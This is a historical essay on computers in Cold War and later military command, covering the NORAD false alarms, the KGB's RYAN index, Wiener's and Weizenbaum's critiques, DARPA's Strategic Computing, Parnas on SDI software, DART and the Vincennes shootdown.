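SAC started its engines again, although NORAD was then looking for a fault that produced such displays. The missile display conference ended after about four minutes, but SAC kept its crews on alert for 17 minutes. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) lists this event among the threat assessment conferences, probably by mistake. Hart and Goldwater leave it out of their list, and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written on the day of the event, puts it below that level.

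Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip. Four analyses ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause. The explanation is good but incomplete. In July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD could not make the circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. A chip that only turned zeros into 2s would also not explain the 9,000 missiles on the alternate centre's screen on 28 May, or the six on the Pentagon's screen on 6 June.

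The chip's failure caused an alarm because the line-test message had space for missile numbers. NORAD changed the test to a format without that space. It also added a screen that showed what it was sending to the other posts, and error checks on outgoing messages. One of these, a cyclic redundancy check, works by division. For example, the sending computer could treat the message as a number, divide it by 7 and attach the remainder, which for 000 is 0. If a faulty chip further along changed the message to 200, the receiver would divide by 7, get a remainder of 4 instead of 0, and reject the message. Real checks use long strings of binary digits and a much larger divisor.

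SAC also changed its instructions so that, under most conditions, its duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

### The official verdicts

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. They thought the system as a whole had worked, because people had judged the false data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. But staff at the posts had seemed confused even after they knew the data were false, and the senators asked whether the same officers could have recognised real missiles during such confusion.

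Brown was more worried in his June 1980 memorandum to Carter. He wrote that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". He was also determined that repeated false alarms should not lead officers to ignore a real one. About a week later he sent Carter suggested answers to questions from the public, which said there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. The two documents are consistent, since both assume that people would catch errors, but the private one gives a better idea of how much the system depended on them.

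The senators and GAO disagreed about why the computers were inadequate. Hart and Goldwater blamed purchasing rules that treated warning computers like those for payroll, and recommended an exemption. GAO found no link between the rules and the failures. It compared NORAD's upgrade, a system of 84 computers with more than ten million instructions, with a typical one:

| Stage | Typical upgrade | NORAD's upgrade |
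|---|---|---|
| From stating the requirement to awarding the contract | 34 months | 34 months |
| From the contract to first operation | 30 months | 121 months |
| Total | 64 months | 155 months |

The purchase took the normal time, and the delay came afterwards. GAO blamed divided management, with eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. It also blamed a 1970 decision that NORAD must use the standard computers of the military's worldwide command network. These were not designed for real-time work, and NORAD was spending nearly $3 million a year, about a quarter of its software resources, to adapt them. It had also postponed 49 requirements because the machines lacked capacity. According to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), Pentagon computer purchases generally forced users' needs to fit a particular type of equipment.

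This evidence explains why the upgrade was late and weak, but it does not show that better computers would have prevented the alarms, which GAO attributed to procedural errors and insufficient checks on outgoing messages. The management failures were more clearly connected to the November alarm, after which the Air Force found $16 million for the kind of separate test site NORAD had requested.

Outside critics thought the officials had drawn too much comfort from the outcome. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that a false alarm during a real Soviet missile test or a political crisis could have had worse results. He also thought that by blaming a cheap chip or a careless operator, the Pentagon avoided asking whether it had designed the system badly. Sagan's scenarios were hypothetical, but the alarm of 15 March shows that one was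 possible, because the Soviet Union did carry out launches that looked threatening. Odom had already argued, according to the National Security Archive (2019), that the sensors were not good enough to justify launching missiles on warning.

### The network behind the warnings

NORAD had to use the computers of the World Wide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS), a network that linked sensors, command posts and computers so that leaders in Washington could direct forces anywhere. In *The World Wide Military Command and Control System*, a history of the network's organisation, Pearson (2000) writes that the system often failed when officers needed it.

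In 1978 the armed forces held Nifty Nugget, an exercise in mobilising for a war. Participants could hold a conference through linked computers, but computers unexpectedly failed when participants left the conference to do other work. One command eventually told its staff to stop using the feature. The network also performed badly that year when the Joint Chiefs tried to manage the American response to a crisis in Guyana. In response to press criticism, the Pentagon said that the network's 12 main computers had been available on average 95.5 per cent of the time. At that rate, if the computers failed independently, all 12 would have been working at once only about 58 per cent of the time (0.955 to the power 12).

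GAO published a harsh report on the network in December 1979, a month after the November alarm. It found that no single person or office was responsible for the computers, that most of them had no independent power supply, and that they processed jobs in batches, a method better suited to accounting than to a crisis. According to Pearson, the Pentagon gave GAO only about two-thirds of the information it asked for. Officials answered that the computers handled routine operations well and had trouble only under extraordinary demands, but the system was built for emergencies.

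Pearson attributes much of the trouble to rivalry. In 1979 the head of the agency that ran the Pentagon's communications proposed putting the network under central control, and the services attacked his plan as an attempt to take their money and duties. Pearson also describes the firing of John Bradley, an engineer at the same agency who had persistently criticised the network's reliability.

### RYAN's indicators and index

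NORAD watched for missiles in flight, while the KGB's RYAN programme, named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", tried to find out whether the United States was preparing a launch.

The entrepreneur Steve Blank gives a popular account of the programme, written as a warning to the Pentagon about predictive software. Blank, in *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War*, describes two parts. Agents abroad reported on 292 indicators, such as:

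- signs that the American government was activating its plans for surviving a war
- unusual activity around government offices, including the White House car park
- the amount of blood held in blood banks
- people with access to secrets moving into specially equipped, secure accommodation.

Some indicators reflected how the Soviet Union and its allies would themselves have prepared for war.

More than 200 KGB employees entered the data into a computer model. The model combined the indicators with military, political and economic information, some 40,000 factors in total, to calculate Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Soviet leaders considered the balance stable at 70 per cent or more, and by 1983 the figure had fallen to 45 per cent. Blank gives no formula and cites no documents for these numbers, so they are hard to assess.

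The index could have been accurate and still a poor warning, because it measured relative strength. The United States was deploying new missiles, but the conclusion that a stronger United States would attack came from the people who chose the 70 per cent threshold.

Moscow's demand for reports also affected their content. According to Blank, most KGB station chiefs and officers thought the fear of attack was paranoid but reported what they believed their leaders wanted to hear. Even honest reports could mislead if the computer treated related ones as separate evidence, the same kind of error that the Hamlet Evaluation System made. Suppose, with invented figures, that the White House car park is full late at night in 90 per cent of the weeks before an attack and in 60 per cent of ordinary weeks. One report of a full car park then multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. If the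 odds were 1 to 10,000, they become 1.5 to 10,000, which is still negligible. If agents send 20 such reports about different offices and the computer counts each separately, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5 to the power 20, about 3,300, to roughly 1 to 3. But if a budget dispute was keeping all the officials late, the 20 reports amount to one piece of evidence and the odds have hardly changed.

### Did Soviet leaders believe it?

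In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its staffs moved to alternative headquarters and practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. By then, Blank writes, Soviet leaders "truly believed a nuclear war was coming", and RYAN's output had helped convince them that an American first strike was probable. He concludes that the superpowers came close to war largely because of the software.

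The best evidence that the Soviet side took the exercise seriously is a military alert. In *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, Jones and Hoffman cite American intelligence records showing that the Soviet Union put fighter-bombers with nuclear bombs on 24-hour alert in East Germany, including "preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons". They think the records confirm a war scare.

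An alert is weaker evidence of what leaders believed. SAC crews started their engines in June 1980 on data that officers already doubted, because dismissing a real attack would have been so dangerous, and Soviet commanders may have loaded their aircraft for the same reason. The records also concern the forces, and do not show that RYAN prompted the alert. Some months later the Soviet defence minister said publicly that it was difficult to tell a large NATO exercise from preparations for an attack. He may have meant it, but he also had an interest in making NATO's exercises look reckless. The historian Simon Miles has argued that the war scare is largely a myth.

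Blank's own account weakens his claim about the software. He writes that RYAN amplified a fear the leaders already had, and that nobody knows why they thought the United States would strike first, though he suggests the memory of the German surprise attack of 1941 as one reason. On this evidence, RYAN is better described as a decision aid that reflected its users' assumptions than as a cause of the crisis. How much weight the leaders gave its figures remains unsettled.

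### Why one warning could be checked

The false alarms at NORAD were specific warnings that missiles were in the air and would land within half an hour. The officers could check them against satellites and radars that did not depend on the faulty component. Even if they had done nothing, the predicted time of impact would have passed without a strike, as it did in October 1979.

RYAN's index gave no date for an attack, so a quiet month could not rule out an attack in the next one. Moscow also had no second source that worked differently, since much of the evidence came from agents answering the same list of questions. To test an indicator, the KGB would have needed to know how full the car parks and blood banks were in years when nobody in Moscow expected a war, and how often those levels had changed for ordinary reasons. Even an officer in Washington who thought the exercise was absurd could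 raise the calculated risk of war by counting the cars correctly.

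## The dispute over automated command, 1960–1991

The KGB agents who counted cars could follow their instructions exactly and still mislead the leaders who issued them. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had warned in 1960 that machines would cause the same trouble, perhaps too quickly for anyone to correct it. Over the next thirty years, scientists, officers and senators argued about how much of a commander's work computers could and should do.

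### Wiener's warning and Samuel's answer

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people have put in, so that they can always step in and change what it does. He pointed to IBM's checkers (draughts) programs. The simplest game-playing programs scored each possible move with a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained and mobility. A learning program also reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer.

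Speed made the problem worse, because people might understand what a machine was doing only after it had finished. Wiener added that an off switch is no use to an operator who doesn't know when to use it. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, for example, might go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared such an operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel the position of his limbs.

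Wiener thought learning machines might well come to control the launching of nuclear weapons. Nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, so they would have to learn from war games, and a game needs a scoring rule. Suppose the rule gives ten points for each enemy base destroyed and takes away five for each home city lost. A war that destroys 40 bases and costs 60 cities scores 100, while peace scores nothing, so the machine will choose war. Wiener advised making sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

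Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal four months later. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*).

Samuel's reply is a fair answer to the part of Wiener's article that compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who end up dominating their masters. It doesn't answer the example of the bottle factory, where the machine has no will and does exactly what its owner asked. Samuel also allowed for "subsidiary" intentions that follow from the programmer's rules. A programmer may not have worked out all of these, which is what worried Wiener.

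Wiener had once held a view close to Samuel's. In 1952 he wrote that machines threatened people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, found the 1952 paper mostly level-headed, but attributed its complacency partly to Wiener's belief that computers would always be severely limited. He called Wiener's later concern "an almost paranoid obsession". He thought events had shown the fears to be largely unjustified, because computers had contributed so much to progress. That is evidence about computers in general, but weak evidence about weapons that nobody had yet used in a nuclear war. In another version of the same comments, Samuel wrote that recent developments would have greatly increased Wiener's concern.

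Wiener put part of the blame on people. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness", because people were so impressed by the word "machine" that they stopped asking what machines could and could not do.

### Westmoreland's battlefield

In a speech published as *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff, told a friendly audience in October 1969 that the Army in Vietnam had plenty of firepower and mobility but had struggled to find the enemy. New sensors had helped, and he expected future commanders to locate, track and target enemy forces "almost instantaneously" with data links, computer-assisted intelligence and automated fire control. The Army would then need fewer troops to pin an enemy down, since it could follow him continually and fire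 from a distance. Westmoreland thought the country was "no more than 10 years" from the automated battlefield.

Westmoreland described a decision aid that kept the commander in charge. *Seeing, Knowing, and Deciding* (Reynolds, 2022) quotes his hope that the system would help commanders make "sound and timely decisions". But he also wanted to be able to destroy "anything we locate" almost at once, which would leave a commander little time to ask what the sensors had located.

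Senator William Proxmire raised this objection in July 1970. He said that sensors could not tell soldiers from women and children, and that whole villages might die if aircraft scattered explosives over wide areas. Senator Barry Goldwater complained that Proxmire had discussed a highly classified subject, although Proxmire had relied on trade and military magazines. A Senate subcommittee that included Goldwater then held three days of closed hearings in November. The student newspaper Oregon Daily Emerald (1972) covered the dispute in a mocking article on the automated battlefield.

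Major General John Deane answered for the military there. He said an operator might hear voices through a microphone and conclude from the conversation that they belonged to the enemy. Otherwise a commander had to use what he knew about the position of friendly forces, and Deane believed that commanders who had doubts would not fire. This is reasonable, but an officer who sees only a pattern of activations may have no reason for doubt. Another witness, Major Jerry Hudson, was asked about false alarms and said the term had been "stricken from the vocabulary" in favour of "non targetable activation".

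Estimates of the cost also differed, because the project had no budget line or central office. Proxmire put spending so far at more than $2 billion, and Senator John Stennis, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, put it at no more than $1.685 billion. The subcommittee found that Congress had appropriated $3.25 billion, some of it still unspent. *Business Week* estimated an eventual cost of $20 billion, which the Army rejected without offering its own figure. The Army still had no automated battlefield in 1979, when Westmoreland's ten-year forecast ended.

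### Weizenbaum's case

Better sensors might have met Proxmire's objection, but they would not have satisfied Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist whose 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* contained the claim about bombed hamlets. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, a calculation that can eventually be programmed, from choosing, which requires judgment that draws on compassion and wisdom a computer will always lack.

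In a passage quoted in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum argued that people "ought not" to give computers judicial decisions or psychiatric judgments to make, though he accepted that computers can make them and might even reach the "correct" ones. Lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, *What computers shouldn't do*, include battlefield planning among his examples of such tasks. They also give a second reason, that large programs become incomprehensible. A programmer may know how a chess program works without being able to explain one of its moves.

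One reply to the moral argument is that if a computer's plan would kill fewer civilians than an officer's, the officer needs a good reason to prefer his own. The second argument is harder to answer, because an officer who approves a plan without access to the reasons for it cannot tell whether it rests on a mistake.

Weizenbaum also criticised scientists who recast moral questions as technical ones. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, another set of notes from the University of St Andrews, gives his example of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing in Vietnam. They did not think moral opposition would be enough, so they proposed landmines as an alternative. Weizenbaum probably meant the Jasons, whose proposal became Igloo White. But they had also told McNamara that the bombing was not working, an argument he was more likely to act on than a moral one.

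### What Strategic Computing was to do

In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing programme, a much larger attempt to bring computers into command. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, traces the programme to several pressures. A Pentagon advisory panel had ranked artificial intelligence second among technologies likely to transform defence in the 1990s. In 1982 Japan had announced a national project to build intelligent computers, and President Reagan wanted to compete with the Soviet Union through technology.

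DARPA's leaders disagreed about how to proceed. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, wanted to pay for better chips, processors and software and let applications follow. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, wanted to start from specific military machines that would force the technology to improve. Congress would not provide money without concrete objectives and milestones, so Cooper's approach won. The published plan of October 1983 promised three main applications:

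- an autonomous land vehicle, which would drive itself
- a "pilot's associate", which would advise the pilot of a combat aircraft
- a battle management system for the Navy.

Besides displaying ships on a map, the Navy system was to combine uncertain reports, suggest what the enemy might do next, and propose and compare possible actions. It would recommend one and explain why. An officer would then choose an action, and the system would help draw up the orders. Reynolds notes that DARPA's planners wanted "intelligent capabilities for planning and reasoning" that would help commanders in "unpredictable" situations.

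The method was the expert system, a program that stores specialists' knowledge as rules and chains them together. Here is a simplified case:

1. If a ship's sonar is broken and repairs will take more than three days, treat the ship as unavailable for escort.
2. If a convoy has fewer than four available escorts, look for a replacement.
3. Among ships with working sonar and enough fuel, propose the one that can arrive soonest.

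When a sonar fails, the program applies the rules in turn and names a replacement. It can also list the rules that led to its choice, which partly answers Weizenbaum's complaint about incomprehensible programs. An officer could easily check a list of three rules but would find a list of hundreds much harder to check.

### The objections of the computer scientists

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), founded in California in the early 1980s out of concern about nuclear war, became the programme's best-known critic. Severo Ornstein, one of its founders, wrote an assessment with two other members, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman. Salisbury quotes them as calling the plan "a combination of ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism", and a habit of exaggerating in scientific proposals.

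The critics objected mainly to the word "unpredictable". They thought DARPA was offering artificial intelligence as a remedy for the uncertainty of war, which was what it handled worst, because rules cover only the situations that programmers or specialists thought of. For example, if a replacement escort is in an allied port and the ally's government has just forbidden warships to leave, a program with no rule about permission to sail will still propose that ship, while a staff officer who has heard the news will not.

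They also feared that the programme would create a need for more automation. If one side's computers planned faster, the other side would want faster ones, until people could no longer keep up. DARPA's own planners had written that defence against nuclear missiles would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems because it had to react so quickly.

In a separate paper, Smith further argued that engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification fits the world. In October 1960 a new warning radar in Greenland reported a missile attack when it was receiving echoes from the rising moon. The equipment had not broken, but its designers had not allowed for such echoes.

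Supporters answered that officers would keep control, and that the armed forces already depended on computers, whose faults could be reduced by better research. The first argument was fair for the Navy's system, since a human staff would read its proposals, but not for missile defence. As for the second, expert systems did work well in narrow fields, but commanding a fleet at war is a broader task.

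### Parnas and missile defence

Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in March 1983 and separate from Strategic Computing, was the hardest case in the dispute. The Pentagon hoped to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight, starting in the few minutes when their engines were burning and they were easiest to see. Computers would have to track thousands of objects, tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons. No president could approve each shot, so he could at most give advance permission for the system to operate. This would have delegated the decision to fire to computers, which the Navy's aids did not do.

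David Parnas, a software engineer and longtime consultant to the Navy, joined a panel advising the project on battle management and resigned in 1985, though he did not object to military work. In a set of short essays explaining his decision, he argued that nobody could make the software trustworthy because of how programs differ from other engineered things.

A bridge that holds 10 tons and 20 tons will almost certainly hold 15, because its behaviour changes smoothly with the load. A program's behaviour can change completely when one digit changes, so a test of one case is weaker evidence about other cases. Testers also cannot try every case, since a program that depends on only 300 independent yes-or-no conditions can meet 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

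Large programs nevertheless become fairly reliable, mostly because people use them for years and correct the faults that appear. Parnas argued that missile defence software could not go through this process, for four connected reasons:

- Its designers could not know in advance exactly what Soviet missiles and decoys would look like.
- The enemy would be destroying sensors, computers and communication links while the system was running.
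- Nobody could hold a realistic test short of a nuclear war.
- The war would be over before programmers could find a fault and correct it.

Parnas was no more hopeful about expert systems. Programmers typically improve them by adding a rule whenever they find a case the old rules do not cover, and he thought this made the programs' behaviour hard to predict.

The panel that Parnas had left reached the opposite conclusion. Its members agreed that a single, centrally controlled program would be too risky, and recommended many loosely connected battle stations that could fight independently. A fault in one would not disable the rest, and engineers could test one station and draw conclusions about the whole. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's best-known operating system, told senators he saw no reason engineers could not build the software with existing methods.

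Parnas replied that the stations could not be truly independent. They would need to share observations to pick out decoys, and stations running the same program would probably share its faults. Supporters also argued that an imperfect defence could still deter an attack because Soviet planners would not know how well it worked. This is a better argument for the project, but accepting it means giving up Reagan's original hope of making nuclear weapons obsolete, because American leaders who did not trust the shield would have to keep their own missiles.

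In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment largely sided with Parnas, judging that the system would have a significant probability of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. The United States never deployed the shield Reagan had proposed, so neither side's prediction about the software was tested.

### Launching on warning

Launching on warning means firing missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. Land-based missiles sit in fixed silos, and by the early 1980s American planners feared that accurate Soviet warheads could destroy most of them. The case for launching on warning was that a surprise attack would gain Soviet leaders little if they expected the missiles to leave before the warheads arrived.

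Opponents answered that American submarines would survive an attack and could retaliate later, so no president needed to act on a warning that might be false. They also pointed out how little time he would have. As a rough illustration, if a Soviet missile took 30 minutes to arrive, officers might need five minutes to detect and assess the launch, aides another five to reach and brief the president, and crews ten to receive the order and get their missiles clear. That would leave him ten minutes to decide.

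Both sides could cite the false alarms of 1979–1980. Officers soon doubted the data, but in one case they took about as long to stand the crews down as a Soviet missile would have taken to arrive. American officials said they did not depend on launching on warning, but refused to rule it out. That refusal kept Soviet planners uncertain, and it also required the armed forces to be able to launch on warning.

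Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued the Secretary of Defense over this capability, arguing that it unconstitutionally gave computers the power to start a war. The courts dismissed the case as a political question that judges could not settle, without ruling on his claim about the computers.

The decision formally remained with the president, who would have to give the order. But a president with ten minutes and one computed report would be much like Wiener's patient, able to act without any independent way of telling whether he should. His officers had two separate sources, the satellites and the radars, while he would have to rely on their summary.

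### What the programme cost and delivered

DARPA spent more than $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993. The money also paid for chips, parallel computers, which divide a calculation among many processors, and other work in artificial intelligence, so only part of it went to battle management aids. Salisbury's account of the four fields of artificial intelligence shows uneven results.

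| Field | Intended mainly for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine vision | Autonomous land vehicle | Progress on specific uses, but slower and less accurate than people |
| Understanding written language | Battle management | Moved into military and commercial use |
| Speech recognition | Battle management and the pilot's associate | Moved into military and commercial use |
| Expert systems | All three applications | Useful in narrow, customised forms, but no general tool |

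The most damaging failure was that the systems did not generalise. A vision system built for driving could not be adapted for a factory, and faster computers did not solve the problem, although the programme's founders at DARPA had hoped they would. Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office in 1985, doubted that general systems were feasible and redirected the work towards particular military uses.

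Congress also cut DARPA's budget by $47.5 million at the end of 1985, and a new law then imposed automatic cuts across the government. Managers wrote a plan for a second phase but never released it, and no annual report or testimony to Congress mentioned the programme after 1988. By 1990 its original aims for artificial intelligence had disappeared.

Salisbury concludes that the programme promised too much, and compares its successes to treasure salvaged from a wreck. The critics of 1984 were right about general machine intelligence. It is unclear whether they were also right to fear that commanders would trust such systems too far, because DARPA never produced the general system they were worried about.

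The Navy received working tools, including a prototype at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii that tracked the readiness of ships and proposed replacements when one became unavailable. This helped staff, but it was a much simpler task than forecasting what an enemy would do.

### DART and the Gulf deployment

DARPA's best-known success in military planning was a logistics tool. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American staff had to move forces and their equipment to Saudi Arabia. A deployment plan was a very long list of each unit's starting point, destination, weight and required arrival date. Planners had to check whether the available ships, aircraft and ports could carry it out. Changing the list and testing it again was slow on older computers.

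The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, put the list in a database that planners could edit on screen and linked it to programs that simulated the transport. DARPA's contractors built a prototype in weeks. Staff used it during the crisis to plan the movement of forces from Europe, months after the first American units had arrived in Saudi Arabia.

A small example with made-up numbers shows how planners worked with it. Three units, weighing 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000 tons, must all be ashore by day 22. They unload at one port, which handles 10,000 tons a day, starting on day 15.

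1. The planner enters the units in that order and runs the simulation.
2. The first unit finishes on day 18, the second on day 21 and the third on day 23, a day late.
3. The planner moves the third unit to a smaller port that handles 5,000 tons a day, and runs the simulation again.
4. That unit now finishes on day 18, and every unit is on time.
5. The planner asks the officers on the spot whether the roads from the smaller port can take the traffic. If they cannot, the planner tries something else.

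In this use, DART gave planners information, and they revised the plan after each run. It resembled Project SCOOP's triangular procedure more than linear programming, because it worked out the consequences of a plan and left planners to come up with others. Its speed let them try more alternatives.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report in their widely used textbook on artificial intelligence that the system handled up to 50,000 vehicles, cargo items and people at a time, and produced in hours plans that would have taken weeks by older methods. The comparison is with very slow methods and covers only planning time, and ships still took weeks to sail to the Gulf.

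The textbook also repeats DARPA's statement that this one application more than repaid the agency's investment in artificial intelligence over 30 years. The claim may be true, but DARPA was judging its own spending and had good reason to defend it soon after Strategic Computing had faded. Russell and Norvig give no calculation, and a proper one would need the total spent on artificial intelligence, the money DART saved, and an estimate of what planners would have managed without it. Some of the saving probably came from an ordinary database, a better screen and faster computers, which the Pentagon could have bought without 30 years of artificial intelligence research.

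## Aegis and Patriot: air defence decisions under fire, 1988–2003

Planners using DART had time to revise and retest a plan, but air defence crews on the US Navy's Aegis ships and in the US Army's Patriot missile batteries had a few minutes at most to decide whether an approaching object was an enemy and whether to fire. Between 1988 and 2003 an Aegis cruiser shot down an airliner, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and another Patriot battery failed to fire at a missile that killed 28 soldiers.

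### How a radar track becomes a target

Both systems use a radar that follows many objects at once and, as in SAGE, a computer that turns the detections into tracks. The next step is to identify each track. One aid is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ship or ground station sends a radio query and the aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Military aircraft use Mode II, civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, and Mode IV is encrypted so that an enemy cannot imitate it. A correct Mode IV reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply proves little, because the transponder may be broken or switched off.

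Aegis crews identify most tracks themselves, but they can also give the computer rules, known as doctrine, for labelling tracks or alerting operators. On the cruiser USS Vincennes, one rule would have labelled an unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if it was flying above 55,000 feet at more than 1,150 knots, which is much higher and faster than an airliner flies.

Aegis can also fire automatically at tracks that meet criteria the crew has set in advance. The Vincennes was not using its long-range missiles in this way on 3 July 1988. The captain's standing orders allowed only him and his tactical action officer to release weapons. One of the ship's two close-in guns, a last defence against missiles, was in automatic mode but had "hold fire" switched on.

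Patriot's computer goes further and classifies tracks itself, using their flight profile and IFF response. The crew can operate the battery in two ways. In one, the computer displays a threat and a soldier has to order the launch. This is the second level of the scale set out at the start, where a computer recommends an action. In the other, the computer launches unless a soldier stops it, which is the third level.

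### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

In 1988 Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, where the US Navy was escorting tankers. After an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, American commanders told their captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

On the morning of 3 July, the Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery were exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The Airbus was carrying about 290 people and was 27 minutes late. Bandar Abbas was also a military airfield, and Iran had recently moved at least one F-14 fighter there.

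Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His investigators compared the ship's computer recordings with the crew's testimony. The table gives times in Iranian time and ranges in nautical miles.

| Time | Range | Height | What the crew did or reported |
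|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 ft | An operator marks the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy", and several men believe they hear a report of an F-14 |
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 ft | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 ft | The ship sends its first warning on the military distress frequency |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 ft | The ship sends its first warning on the civil distress frequency, the identification supervisor reports an F-14 signal, and one of the ship's guns jams |
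| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away, and an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 ft | The captain, Will Rogers, holds his fire |
| 10:23 | 14 | 12,000 ft | An operator reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24:05 | under 12 | over 12,370 ft | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 ft | Two missiles hit the airliner |

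A standing order applied the label "unknown assumed enemy" to every track originating in Iran. When the officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Headquarters could not check the identification in the time available, but it agreed to the plan to fire and told the ship to warn the aircraft first.

The recordings also show how much the launch depended on people. One operator pressed the button to request a guidance radar more than 20 times, but the computer rejected the requests because the officer responsible had not finished authorising the engagement. That officer pressed "engage" four times, and each time the computer prompted him to select a weapon. He pressed the correct button three seconds after Rogers had turned the key.

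The computer supplied a track, and an operator typed the label "F-14" on it by hand. The computer did not identify the aircraft as hostile, propose firing at it, or give an automatic alert about any approaching aircraft during the engagement. The shooting-down therefore belongs at the first level of the scale, where a result informs the person who decides.

### The recordings against the reports

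Analysts at a naval laboratory in Virginia found that the airliner had climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles struck. It had stayed within its air corridor and had sent only a Mode III transponder code, 6760. The crew of the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, also saw a climbing aircraft with a Mode III code, and two of them concluded that it was a flight carrying pilgrims.

The F-14 report probably came from a second way of reading IFF signals. Aegis automatically sent an IFF signal to each aircraft and attached the reply to the right track. On a separate panel, the identification supervisor could choose the distance at which to listen for replies, but he had to change this setting by hand as the aircraft moved. If he left it at 47 miles, the distance to the airfield, then by 10:20 he was listening 13 miles behind the airliner. He saw Mode II code 1100, which American intelligence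 associated with Iranian F-14s. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment. Conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, and he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

The false report of a descent is harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, who gave the report, had a screen that would have shown the altitude increasing. Three other men supported him, although the investigators could not tell whether they had reached the same conclusion independently.

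A reused track number may have contributed. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, then adopted the number 4131 that the Sides had given it. A few minutes later, a British ship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Two men on the Vincennes later recalled the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, although it was actually doing about 380. They may have called up 4474 and read the friendly aircraft's data. The similar speeds fit this explanation, but the recordings show only one operator selecting 4474 after the change to 4131, for five seconds. The computers also did not record what Rogers and the officers beside him called up on their consoles.

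General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagreed about whether this error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal" in the decision to fire. Crowe thought this unlikely, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. He also argued that without the F-14 report the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He was right about the label, but the rules of engagement also required positive identification unless an aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. A fast descent towards the ship looked much more like hostile intent than a steady climb did.

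### Stress, displays and the captain

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the testimony and the recordings differed. They suggested that "scenario fulfilment" might apply, in which people who are sure what is happening may reject data that do not fit. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the 4 July holiday weekend, and Iranian F-14s had been flying from Bandar Abbas every day. In the previous month, American ships had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military and two were airliners.

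The crew's expectations also led them to read too much into the airliner's silence. The Vincennes sent most of its warnings on the military distress frequency, which American briefers had told crews that airliners would not answer. The warnings on the civil frequency described an unknown aircraft by its course and speed, and Fogarty found that such messages did not make clear which aircraft a ship was calling. The last warning, which the Sides sent about a minute before Rogers fired, included the transponder code, which a pilot could recognise more easily. Crowe still blamed the airline's crew for failing to monitor the civil frequency. But obeying such warnings could also be dangerous, as on 8 June, when a British Airways flight near Dubai obeyed one from an American ship and almost collided with another airliner.

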